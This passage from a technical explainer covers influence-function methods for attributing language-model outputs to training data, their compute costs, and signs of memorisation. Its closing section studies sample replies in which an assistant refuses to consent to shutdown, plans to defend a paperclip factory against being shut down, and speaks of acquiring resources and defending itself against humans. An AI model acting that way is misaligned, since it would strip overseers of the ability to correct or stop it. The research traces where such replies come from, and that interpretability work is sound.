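where α is a small constant and a random batch of data stands in for G at each step. Finally it multiplies r by α. In the damped example, v = 3 and G + λ = 2, so the answer should be 1.5. With α = 0.25, the successive estimates are 0.75, 1.13, 1.31 and 1.41. Stopping early leaves the estimate too small, which is why Bae and colleagues warn that a shortened LiSSA run acts like extra damping. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, accurate results can take thousands of steps, and every new query starts the process again.

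K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds a simplified matrix that is easy to invert. It first treats the layers of the network as independent, which discards any interaction between a parameter in one layer and a parameter in another. Within a layer, the gradient for a single token has a simple form. If a is the list of numbers entering the layer and s the gradient with respect to the numbers leaving it, the gradient for the weight connecting input i to output j is aᵢ × sⱼ. The layer's part of G is therefore an average of products of a's and s's, and K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

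G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of s sᵀ

The Kronecker product ⊗ builds a large matrix from two smaller ones by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its part of G has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have 272 million. Inverting the product also takes less computation, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only A and S need to be inverted.

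K-FAC assumes that a and s are unrelated, so its estimate can be wrong when they are related. For example, in a layer with a single weight and two tokens, one token might have a = 1 and s = 3 and the other a = 3 and s = 1. The true average of a²s² is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of s², which are both 5, and estimates the curvature as 25, nearly three times the true value.

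EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one afresh. It splits A and S into their eigenvectors, directions along which a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and collects these in the matrices Q_A and Q_S. It then writes

G ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one number for each weight in the layer. Each number is the average squared gradient along its direction. In the example with two tokens this gives the correct value, 9. Damping is easy as well, since it only adds λ to each number in Λ. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average of these numbers in each layer.

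Grosse and colleagues computed the gradients for this fit using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions rather than the tokens that actually follow in the training text. This is the right procedure for estimating G. A document's gradient is also a sum over hundreds of related tokens. To handle this, they estimated the directions as if the tokens were independent and then computed Λ from whole-sequence gradients.

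EK-FAC still misses interactions between layers and any others that its directions fail to separate. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the MLP layers, which process each token on its own and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, and they simplified the matrices further for the largest models. EK-FAC's correction may not always be worthwhile. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve attribution in their smaller models, and it required another pass over the training data, so they used plain K-FAC on compressed gradients.

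EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so a score is the sum of the layers' contributions. Grosse and colleagues can split it further by token. A token's gradient also carries information from the text before and after it, so a comma can be credited with the influence of the sentence around it. A token's share of the score therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token.

To check EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared its scores with the proximal response, not with retraining. They tested it on several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, the smallest of the four they studied. For the small networks, they scored 500 random training examples and averaged the results over ten choices of test example. For the language model, they used five queries, including the one about shutdown. EK-FAC and LiSSA both tracked the proximal response better than the gradient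 dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, over several queries, orders of magnitude faster. In the language model test, the sequences EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

This supports the curvature approximation but does not show whether the proximal response was the right target. For the language model, the target was also approximate, because Grosse and colleagues could obtain it only by running many optimisation steps. They did not repeat the check on the 52-billion-parameter model.

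### Compressed and normalised gradients

EK-FAC makes the query's side of the calculation cheap, but every document still needs a gradient as large as the model (the next section deals with the cost of this). Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar so that they could compute each document's gradient once, store it in compressed form and use it for any later query. A document or query z goes through the formula

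g(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

and the influence score is the dot product of the two results after scaling each to length 1.

V holds an estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter, which the training algorithm had already computed. Dividing each gradient by the square root of V keeps a few parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating every comparison. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 randomly weighted sums, a reduction of about 120,000 to one for the 8-billion-parameter model. The projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, though small differences between documents can be lost.

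R takes the place of the Hessian. It records which of the compressed numbers tend to be large together, and the formula uses it to scale down the common patterns. When Chang and colleagues computed R from training text alone, many top documents matched only the template of the test questions. So they mixed in a matrix computed from the test queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, to suppress whatever the queries had in common. This is sensible if the shared wording is only a nuisance, but a researcher interested in the shared form of the questions would be suppressing what they want to study. It also means that the ranking of documents for one query can depend on which other queries are in the test set.

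Scaling the gradients to length 1 turns the score into a cosine similarity, which compares only their directions. Without this step, a document with an unusually large gradient can rank near the top for almost any query. For example, if the processed query gradient is (1, 0), a document with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, while a document with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1. After normalisation the scores are 0.6 and 1, so the second document, whose gradient has the same direction as the query's, ranks first.

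Normalisation can favour very short texts. Suppose a one-line caption and a long article both state the relevant fact, and each has a gradient component of 3 in the query's direction. The caption contains little else and has an unrelated component of 1, while the article covers many other subjects and has an unrelated component of 9. Training on another copy of either would push the model equally far towards the answer, yet the caption's score is 0.95 and the article's is 0.32. Normalised scores also lie between −1 and 1 whatever the size of the effect, so they are not predictions of the change in log-probability. However, normalisation can help recover a passage that the model has memorised so well that its gradient is tiny.

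When the measurement is the loss, the classical formula gives the same number if the query and the document swap places, because H is symmetric. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a similar symmetry. It trains the model for ten steps towards the query and, from the same starting point, for ten steps away from it. It then ranks the training passages by how much their losses differ between the two models. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so a passage that made the query less likely can rank as highly as one that made it more likely.

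### Following the training run

All these scores depend little or not at all on when a document appeared in training, and the influence function has no term for order. Suppose the model with one parameter starts at θ = 0 and is trained on each number once, with θ moving halfway towards that number. If the numbers arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, θ ends at 4.06, and leaving out the 6 would lower this by 1.94. If the 6 comes first, θ ends at 2.5, and leaving out the 6 would lower this by only 0.375, because each later step halves its effect.

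Unrolled differentiation treats the training run as one long formula and works backwards through its steps to calculate how a change in one document's weight would have affected the final parameters. It does not assume that training finished or that there is a single best solution, and it can account for the learning rate, the optimiser and separate stages of training. However, it needs the intermediate results of every step, which makes it impractical for a large model.

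In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed SOURCE, a version that takes less computation. It divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each. A formula much like an influence function can then approximate the combined effect of all the steps in a segment. The experiments needed only six saved copies of the model. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods did, especially when training was unfinished or had several stages. The segments could in principle correspond to pretraining and fine-tuning.

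*MAGIC* (2025) reports even closer agreement with retraining. When the experimenters removed a random 1% of the training data, the method's predictions had a correlation of nearly 1 with the results of retraining, while other methods often stayed below 0.4. The agreement weakened when they removed 20%, because the true response curves away from the straight line as the change in the data grows. This is also why the formula gave 0.75 instead of 0.6 in the example.

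The obstacle is the amount of computation each query needs. An exact calculation starts from the query's measurement and works back through the training run, and it has to repeat this for every new query. SOURCE shortens the process but still needs gradients from several saved models, whereas an influence function needs them from only one. Sindlinger and colleagues left both the exact calculation and SOURCE out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. A researcher might accept that much computation to explain one alarming reply, but a benchmark with a thousand questions would need a thousand times as much.

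## Searching the training data, and what it costs

With EK-FAC, most of the remaining computation for influence scores goes into gradients for the training documents, because each document that might matter needs its own.

A common rule of thumb puts the work at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, running the text through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to get the gradient takes about twice as much again. For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. For their 52-billion-parameter model this comes to

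6 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.12 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1,100 hours for this scan, which covers only 5.1 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Scoring a whole corpus takes about as much computation as one training pass over it, because training does the same forward and backward calculation on every token. Grosse and colleagues put the cost in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a researcher who ran one query at a time would pay that again for each query.

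In practice, researchers score fewer documents or use less compute to score each one. Either shortcut can miss influential documents, and this can bias the evidence towards memorisation or generalisation, depending on the kind of documents missed.

### Filtering by shared words

One way to save is to rank the corpus by the words each document shares with the query, and compute gradients only for the documents at the top. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a family of search formulas that give rare words more weight. They used a slightly modified BM25, in which each shared token has the weight

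ln((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, "clips" would have a weight of 6.9 if it occurred in 1,000 of them, and "in" a weight of 0.11 if it occurred in 900,000. The researchers kept the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences for each query, a thousandth of the number in the larger scan.

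The filter is good at finding near-copies. A version of Natalia's problem with another girl's name would still share "clips", "friends", "April" and "May" with the query. But a recipe that halves the flour and adds up the quantities would probably be filtered out, even if the model had learned to halve numbers from such recipes. Because the filter removes these other candidates before scoring, the researcher would see a list of near-copies and might conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

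Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the filter hides some of the most interesting influences, those between texts that share an idea but few words. The filter also makes queries harder to compare. If two queries have different influential documents, the model may have learned the two answers differently, or the filter may have let through different candidates.

Chang and colleagues' one-step training test suggests how much influence a word search can miss. BM25's top ten passages each raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.83 percentage points on average, and TrackStar's by 2.11. A filter that keeps 10,000 candidates would miss less than this comparison suggests, because a passage outside BM25's top ten can still be among the 10,000.

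### One scan for many queries

A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one scan of the training data can serve many queries. Comparing the gradient of a 512-token sequence with another query takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, roughly 1/1,500 of the work of computing that gradient.

The obstacle is memory, because one gradient of a 52-billion-parameter model fills 104 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving the gradients to disk would not help Grosse and colleagues, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

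They instead compressed the query gradients. The two lists of numbers that K-FAC uses, a and s, determine a token's gradient in a layer, so a query of 30 tokens needs at most 30 pairs of lists per layer. After the gradient is multiplied by the inverse curvature, so few pairs can no longer represent it exactly, but 32 pairs still gave almost the same influence scores. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, 32 pairs take 640,000 numbers instead of 64 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

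This method, called query batching, covers every document, but the researcher has to choose the queries before the scan starts. If the top documents for Natalia's problem give the researcher a reason to try the same problem with different numbers, the researcher has to rerun the whole scan, so it makes sense to include such variants from the start.

### Random samples

Even a shared scan usually covers only a sample of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most of their queries, scanning about 5 million random sequences would find as many highly influential sequences as the word filter did.

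They reached this figure by extrapolation. They scored about 5 million unfiltered sequences and, for each query, fitted a curve to the top 0.01% of scores, or about 500 sequences. A power law fitted best for most queries, so the share of sequences above a given score falls as a fixed power of that score. They then used the curve to calculate how many random sequences they would need to score to find ten that scored as high as the ten best filtered ones.

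For example, suppose that one sequence in 10,000 scores above 0.01, and that the share of sequences above a threshold falls with the square of the threshold. Scores above 0.07 are then 49 times rarer, or one sequence in 490,000. If the tenth-best filtered sequence scored 0.07, the researchers would have to scan about 4.9 million random sequences to find ten that score as high.

The estimate therefore compares random sampling with a biased filter, not with the best documents in the whole corpus. In the example, the highest score grows with the square root of the number of sequences, so the best sequence in a 10-trillion-token corpus would score about 44 times as high as the best of 10 million sequences. Real scores may not follow this pattern in a corpus that large, but Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

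The main weakness of random sampling is that it can easily miss rare sources. If a fact appears in only one document, a 0.05% sample has a 0.05% chance of including it. Even with 1,000 copies scattered through the corpus, the chance of including at least one is only about 40%. Finding no copy in the sample is therefore very weak evidence that the model generalised. A text search of the whole corpus is a much better check for copies, and it needs no gradients.

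Sindlinger and colleagues worked around this problem in their study of grammar and facts by scoring 5 million sentences at a time. For grammar, the sample kept the same proportion of sentences with the relevant construction as the full corpus. For facts, they drew one sample and added all the sentences they had linked to the fact. Adding them is only possible if the researcher already knows which sentences are relevant. It also makes those sentences more common among the candidates than they were in training, which probably makes them easier to find.

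### Stored compressed gradients

Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on the whole corpus, without filtering or sampling. By the rule of thumb, one pass of their 8-billion-parameter model over 160 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, almost five times as many as the scan of 10 million sequences with the larger model. The developers had trained the model on the corpus twice, so one pass took about half as many operations as training. The study then compared 5,415 factual queries with the stored gradients.

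Storing the full gradients of all 365 million passages would take roughly 12 million terabytes at four bytes per number. TrackStar instead stored 65,536 numbers per passage, which took up 87 terabytes. Its corpus appears to be the largest pretraining corpus anyone has scored in full, but it is only 1.6% as large as a 10-trillion-token corpus. At the same rate per token, an index of the larger corpus would fill about 5,400 terabytes.

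This approach considers every document, but it can rank one too low if the compression discards the details that make it relevant. With the 154-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, the benefit of storing more numbers began to level off at around 65,536. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that point, but Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory limits. They suspect that facts need especially many dimensions because a corpus mentions so many people and places.

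In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared compressed and uncompressed methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different selections of the data and checked how well each method predicted the results. The average rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.26 for EK-FAC without compression and 0.18 for TrackStar, which uses compression. Compression may explain only part of the gap, since TrackStar also normalises its gradients and estimates the curvature differently.

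### Smaller models and fewer layers

The computation a search needs is proportional to the number of parameters, so scoring documents on a 1-billion-parameter model takes 1/52 as much computation as on the 52-billion-parameter model. However, a search on the smaller model may miss documents that influence only the larger one. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways, but the most influential documents in the Anthropic study differed greatly between model sizes.

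Another old shortcut is to compute gradients for the last layer alone. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread fairly evenly across their models' layers. The more abstract connections were concentrated in the middle layers, while the layers near the input and output responded more to wording. A search of the last layer alone may therefore favour documents that resemble the query in wording, as a word filter does.

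### Software and reported costs

Two recent open-source libraries handle most of this work. One is Bergson, from researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI. It can either store gradients for reuse, compressed if necessary, or calculate scores as it processes the documents and keep only the scores. The second option needs little storage and no compression but, like query batching, requires the queries in advance. For very large stores, Bergson also has an approximate search, which is faster but can miss some of the best matches.

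Bergson also includes SOURCE and MAGIC, the methods that follow the training run. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to trace biosecurity knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. To limit the computing resources needed, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and kept the original parameters fixed. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Following a whole training run is therefore feasible for fine-tuning at this size, though pretraining such a model involves thousands of times as much text.

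*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its library runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor for each task. Part of the speedup comes from choosing between two exact ways of representing a gradient, which give the same scores. For a 512-token sequence and the layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, keeping the two lists for every token takes 10 million numbers, while the full matrix takes 64 million. For sequences longer than 3,200 tokens, the matrix is smaller. The library estimates the resources each representation would need for each layer and operation, and uses the one that needs less.

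The developers measured the speed-up themselves, in runs of only 512 sequences, about 1/20,000 of the 10-million-sequence scan. Some competing libraries were slower partly because they used uncompressed curvature matrices. But dattri-LLM was still 3.8 times as fast on average as another library, LogIX, when both used the same compression. It also ran on a 110-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs, while the competitors either ran out of memory at that size or could not divide the model between GPUs.

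Even with a threefold speed-up, many searches remain impractical. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method, tested existing methods on a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. It reports that running some of them to completion was not feasible, so it extrapolated their running times from the first few thousand examples.

The two grammar studies used small models and needed far less compute. Dai and colleagues used 190 hours on L40S GPUs to rank 2.4 million sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena in five models. They could score the entire corpus because each model had only 67 million parameters. Training the study's 275 models, nearly all of them to check the rankings, took about 5,700 hours on H100s, which are faster GPUs. Sindlinger and colleagues trained somewhat larger models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and report 1,730 GPU-hours for the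 whole project, including failed runs. They estimate that repeating the published experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

### Access to the model and its data

Calculating influence scores requires the model's weights (the values of its parameters) and the training documents. Developers of closed models usually let outsiders send prompts and read the replies, but don't release the weights or the documents. If an outside evaluator gets a reply from such a model that contains a plea against being shut down, they can't calculate influence scores for it.

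The developer could run the search for the evaluator. With query batching, this would take fairly little compute per question, since one scan can handle hundreds of queries. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer's choice of documents and its report of the scores.

The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen have published the weights but not the full pretraining data. Researchers can calculate a score for any text they supply, but a high score shows only that training on that text would make the answer more likely, not that the text was in the training data. Quirke and colleagues also point out that these developers released only the final checkpoint. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from during training, so outsiders can use them only on their own fine-tuning runs.

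A few developers have published their models' weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints, and the best-known of these models are OLMo and Pythia. With these models, anyone can search the whole corpus for copies of an answer, score the documents the model was trained on, and compare its behaviour before and after a stage of training. Liu and colleagues showed that dattri-LLM can collect gradients from OLMo's own training program without changes to the code. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model further on 512 short sequences from Wikipedia, so they did not search OLMo's pretraining data.

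Such a search would still take a lot of compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 2.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 146,000 hours on the GPU assumed earlier. Most research groups would therefore have to filter or sample the data, even though all of it is public.

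## Signs of memorisation among the most influential documents

Once the documents are ranked by influence score, someone has to read the highest-ranked ones and judge whether the model was repeating its training data. Possible signs of memorisation are documents that contain the answer, influence concentrated in very few documents, high scores, and influence in particular layers of the network. In a study from August 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to look for these signs in large language models. The four models they studied had 810 million to 52 billion parameters and were far smaller than the best models of the time, so the results are more useful for judging the signs than for judging today's models.

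### Documents that contain the answer

The most direct sign of memorisation is a top-ranked document that contains the same text as the answer. Grosse and colleagues checked that their method could detect this by testing it on cases where they already knew what it should find. They chose six passages that the AI assistant could complete from memory: the opening of *Anna Karenina*, part of the Gettysburg Address, part of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, lines from *Hamlet* and from Omar Khayyam, and a proverb about the birds of sorrow. They used the first part of each passage as the prompt and traced the rest. They searched unfiltered training text, so no word filter had favoured copies in advance.

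For all six passages and in every model, the 100 most influential documents contained the passage almost word for word. The top document for Tolstoy's line was a review that begins by quoting the line but is about a different novel, *The Dinner*. For the Gettysburg Address, it was a religious text that reproduces the whole speech.

This control is an easy test because famous passages appear many times in the training data. If 10 million scanned sequences contain 100 copies of a passage, a corpus a thousand times as large would contain about 100,000. The control does not show that influence scores would identify a passage the model had learned from two or three copies.

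For the assistant's ordinary answers, Grosse and colleagues relied mainly on the word filter, which is good at finding near-copies. They examined what they describe as numerous answers and found no clear case of a copied sentence or a paragraph that followed another text idea by idea. They concluded that typical answers were unlikely to be direct copies, but that the model might have memorised text in subtler ways. A five-word stock phrase, for example, would not have met their description of clear copying.

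It also matters which part of the query a document overlaps with. One query asks where a bullet goes if shot straight up with no gravity or air resistance. Paid readers summarised the top documents for this query, and one reported that the top document for the smallest model contained the user's question word for word, in a conversation with Stephen Hawking. This suggests that the test item, or something close to it, was in the training data, but it does not show that the model copied the answer. For the largest model, the second document on the readers' list stated the principle behind the answer, that an object keeps moving at constant velocity if no force acts on it. A model that had stored this sentence would still have to apply it to the bullet.

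### Influence concentrated in a few documents

If a model had memorised an answer from a single document, that document might account for most of the influence on the answer. Grosse and colleagues saw no such case. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This is a high concentration, but 1% of 10 million sequences is still 100,000 sequences.

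The percentages are also crude, because Grosse and colleagues added up only the positive scores, which they suspect understates the concentration. Suppose one document scores 10, 50 others score 0.1 each, and another 50 score −0.1 each. The small scores cancel out, so the whole net effect comes from the first document, but its share of the positive scores is only 67% (10 out of 15).

The concentration of influence also varies between studies. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a later study that included a 35-billion-parameter model, the top 5% of documents accounted for about 20% of the positive influence in one example.

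The scores at the top of the Anthropic lists declined smoothly and roughly followed the power law described earlier. For three of the eight queries, the fitted curve has such a long tail that its standard deviation is infinite, which is another reason to expect higher scores from a larger search. However, a statistical test rejected the fit for two of the eight queries, including "Water is composed of", which is one of the three with an infinite standard deviation.

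None of the eight queries was a famous quotation, so this part of the study does not show what the tail looks like when a model has certainly memorised the answer. Influence might not be concentrated in that case, because thousands of copies of the quotation would share it. A single dominant document would be good evidence that the model had relied on one source, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of generalisation when the source may lie outside the sample.

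### Why the size of a score misleads

On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by e (about 2.7). A score of 0.1 multiplies the probability by about 1.1. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare for the eight queries, and none was above 1.

Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned these answers from many documents together. If training raised the log-probability of a 60-token reply from −600 to −60, a document with a score of 0.1 would account for only 1/5,400 of that increase. The comparison is loose, because the scores describe only small changes to the finished model, but teaching a model a reply of that length would take a great many such documents.

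However, high scores are poor evidence of memorisation, and low ones do not count against it. The table compares two of the famous passages with two school maths problems, the one about Natalia's clips and one that asks how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The last column is calculated from the score.

| Query | Model | High-scoring document | Score | Predicted effect on the answer's probability |
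|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy's line | 52 billion parameters | Book review that quotes the line | 0.009 | × 1.01 |
| Gettysburg Address | 52 billion parameters | Religious text with the whole speech | 0.452 | × 1.57 |
| Natalia's clips | 810 million parameters | Legal text about the clips that secure a lift | 0.411 | × 1.51 |
| Babysitter's pay | 810 million parameters | Text about German politics | 9.924 | × 20,000 |

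The legal text's only connection to the maths problem is the word "clips", yet it scores almost as high as the complete Gettysburg Address and more than 40 times as high as the Tolstoy quotation. One more copy of the text about German politics would supposedly make the correct answer about the babysitter 20,000 times as likely, which is hard to believe.

Scores from different models are not comparable either. For Natalia's problem, the highest score Grosse and colleagues report is 1.089 for the smallest model and 0.083 for the largest.

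They do not explain why the score for Tolstoy's line is so low, but one possible reason is that the model had almost nothing left to learn about it. If the model already gives each of the nine words after "Happy families are all alike" a probability of 0.99, the log-probability of the whole completion is −0.09, and no document could raise it by more than 0.09. The Gettysburg completion has 47 words, so its log-probability has more room to rise. Length can explain only part of the difference, because the Gettysburg completion is about five times as long but its score is 50 times as high. The speech also circulates in slightly different versions, which may leave the model less sure of the exact words.

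Duplicates are another possible reason. If a model has seen a sentence 10,000 times, one more copy makes little difference. Duplicates also make memorisation more likely. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on data without exact and near duplicates. The passages a model is most likely to have memorised may therefore be those whose copies each have the least influence.

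*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) raises a similar problem with self-influence, which measures how much a training example affects the model's predictions on that same example. Near-duplicates can make it an unreliable sign of memorisation, so the paper recommends looking at the influence of all training examples together. A reader of a ranked list can do something similar by counting how many of the top documents contain the answer. For Tolstoy's line, all of the top 100 did, which is much stronger evidence of memorisation than any single document's score.

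### The filter for influence on a few tokens

Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents often looked irrelevant when nearly all of their influence came from a few tokens. They therefore used a rule to set such documents aside. If aᵢ is the share of the score that comes from token i, the rule calculates

√(Σ aᵢ²) / Σ |aᵢ|

and marks the document as spurious if the result is above 2/3. When all the influence comes from a single token, the ratio is 1. It is 0.71 for two tokens with equal shares, 0.58 for three, and 0.04 for all 512 tokens of a sequence. The rule thus removes documents that owe their score almost entirely to one or two tokens. Most of the examples in the paper are the highest-ranked documents that remain after this step.

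Grosse and colleagues did not establish whether the very uneven scores are errors or real effects. This is especially concerning for short answers. If the answer to a test question is the single token "Jupiter", nearly all of the influence of a document that states the fact might come from the one place where the model has to predict "Jupiter". The filter could then remove the document that taught the model the answer, which would be the best evidence of memorisation.

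The filter also lets some irrelevant documents through. For Natalia's problem, the smallest model's most influential documents included five that did little more than repeat tokens such as "add", and the researchers had to skip them. For a question about making paperclips, a document consisting mostly of the word "paper" had a score of 0.910. Repetition probably spreads the influence over enough tokens to keep the ratio low.

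Someone therefore still has to judge whether each document is relevant, and people are good at finding connections. Grosse and colleagues paid crowdworkers to summarise six of the most influential documents for each of seven queries and to describe how each document related to the query. The workers found most of the documents relevant, but the researchers had told them that the documents may have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. One worker linked some website code to the query about a babysitter's pay because the code contained dollar signs. Another linked a text about photographic "shots" to the query about a bullet. The workers saw only high-ranking documents, so the study does not show how often they would have found a connection with a random one.

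### Which layers the influence comes from

In the largest model, Grosse and colleagues found that for the famous quotations, most of the influence came from the upper layers, which are closest to the output. For maths, programming and translation, it came mainly from the middle layers.

For some queries, the researchers also re-ranked the 10,000 most influential documents using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, a user asks the assistant about its goals, and it replies that it wants to become superintelligent and "survive and thrive". With the upper layers alone, the top document was a management text about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". With the middle layers alone, it was an article arguing that a machine with a goal has a reason to preserve itself. With the lower layers alone, the ranking again favoured documents that shared words with the query,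 and the top one was about fake videos.

Upper-layer influence may therefore be a sign that an answer depends on particular words. But it does not distinguish quotations from simple facts, because completions such as "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" showed the same pattern. A model can learn that fact from many differently worded sources without memorising any of them. The pattern was also less consistent in the smallest model, where influence for maths and programming was not clearly concentrated in particular layers.

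The evidence for the quotations comes from only six famous texts, too few to set a share of upper-layer influence above which an answer counts as memorised. But it can help when a list of influential documents is ambiguous. If the top documents share both a phrase and a topic with the answer, and their influence is mostly in the upper layers, the phrase is a more likely explanation of their influence than the topic.

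### A worked case: the assistant that objects to being shut down

The shutdown conversation shows how these signs can be used together on a safety question. The assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and says it enjoys living and learning and would like to go on for as long as possible. Grosse and colleagues traced this reply in their pretrained models, not in the assistant itself.

They published the ten most influential documents for the 52-billion-parameter model:

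1. A scene from the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind.
2. A story about a man who is dying of thirst in the desert and meets a snake.
3. A conversation between geometric shapes about a one-dimensional world.
4. A political commentary on an American intelligence report about jihadists.
5. A list of ready-made chatbot replies about emotions.
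6. A story in which aliens consider whether to let humanity continue existing.
7. A story about a home assistant that refuses to unlock the front door for its owner.
8. An account of a disputed truck sale.
9. A set of online comments addressed to a machine from space.
10. An argument that the state cannot make people donate bone marrow without their consent.

Grosse and colleagues say that the influential documents were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a human or a living thing, often with some desire for self-preservation. The top ten only partly fit this description. Four involve a machine that talks or that people talk to. The desert and alien stories are about survival, and the bone-marrow argument is about consent. The shapes, the commentary and the truck sale have no obvious connection with the reply's subject.

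Even the relevant documents are not always close to the reply. Grosse and colleagues describe Hal as pleading with the crew to stay, but in the passage Hal says it is sorry that they cannot stay and asks why, and a crew member thinks Hal is lonely. In many of the ready-made chatbot replies, the chatbot denies having emotions, which is the opposite of an assistant saying that it enjoys living. These replies may still have made the model more likely to write about a machine's feelings at all.

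Some documents on the list also still share words with the assistant's reply. The political commentary quotes "dependence on the continuation of Muslim-related conflicts", and the assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". The story about the aliens and the reply both contain "continue existing". Such overlaps were much more common for the smallest model, where they seemed to be the main reason that documents ranked highly.

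No document in the list contains the reply or anything close to it. Grosse and colleagues also searched the documents that the word filter selected, and the top result was a comic dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill person's body. It is also related to the reply by theme, as both are about the struggle to get through the day.

#### Two related replies

Two other conversations in which the assistant played a dangerous AI gave similar results. In one, the user asks for a plan to produce many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant suggests defending the factory against attempts to shut it down and continuing until resources run out. This resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone else's expense.

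The top five documents for the largest model were an essay on a computer game based on the thought experiment, an explanation of why AIs with very different goals might all try to gain power, a discussion of machines that might protect themselves by hiding their abilities, an argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and an interview about abolishing suffering. Grosse and colleagues say the top documents were almost entirely about catastrophic risks from AI, which is again somewhat stronger than the published list supports. The last two could still have a connection to the topic, since people who write about superintelligence often write about these subjects too.

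In the other conversation, the assistant says that it wants to become superintelligent and that it would acquire resources and defend itself against humans. The top document for the largest model, with a score of 0.088, was the article about machines that preserve themselves. It gives the example of a robot that disables its own off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if someone turns it off. The article explicitly describes the behaviour in the reply, but in different words.

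#### From the documents to a conclusion

Grosse and colleagues considered several explanations for these replies. The assistant might have joined phrases from its training text without regard to their meaning. It might have learned how fictional or hypothetical AIs tend to behave and imitated them. Or it might have planned how to reach some goal and concluded that it had to keep running to carry out the plan.

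The lack of near-identical sentences counts against the first explanation, at least for long phrases. The documents about self-preserving machines support the second, because they contain examples or descriptions of the behaviour but share few words with the replies. Grosse and colleagues therefore concluded that the assistant was imitating its training text at an abstract level.

If the replies came from planning, the researchers might have expected documents about complex plans among the most influential, and they found none. This is only weak evidence against planning, because a model could learn to plan from a huge number of examples without any single one ranking highly. They preferred imitation because it was the simpler explanation and seemed to be enough.

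A general ability to plan might depend on complex circuits, and influence functions probably miss how such circuits form. The famous quotations showed what a list of influential documents looks like when a model has memorised its answer, but the study has no similar control for planning. It is therefore unclear whether documents about plans would have ranked highly even if the assistant had been planning.

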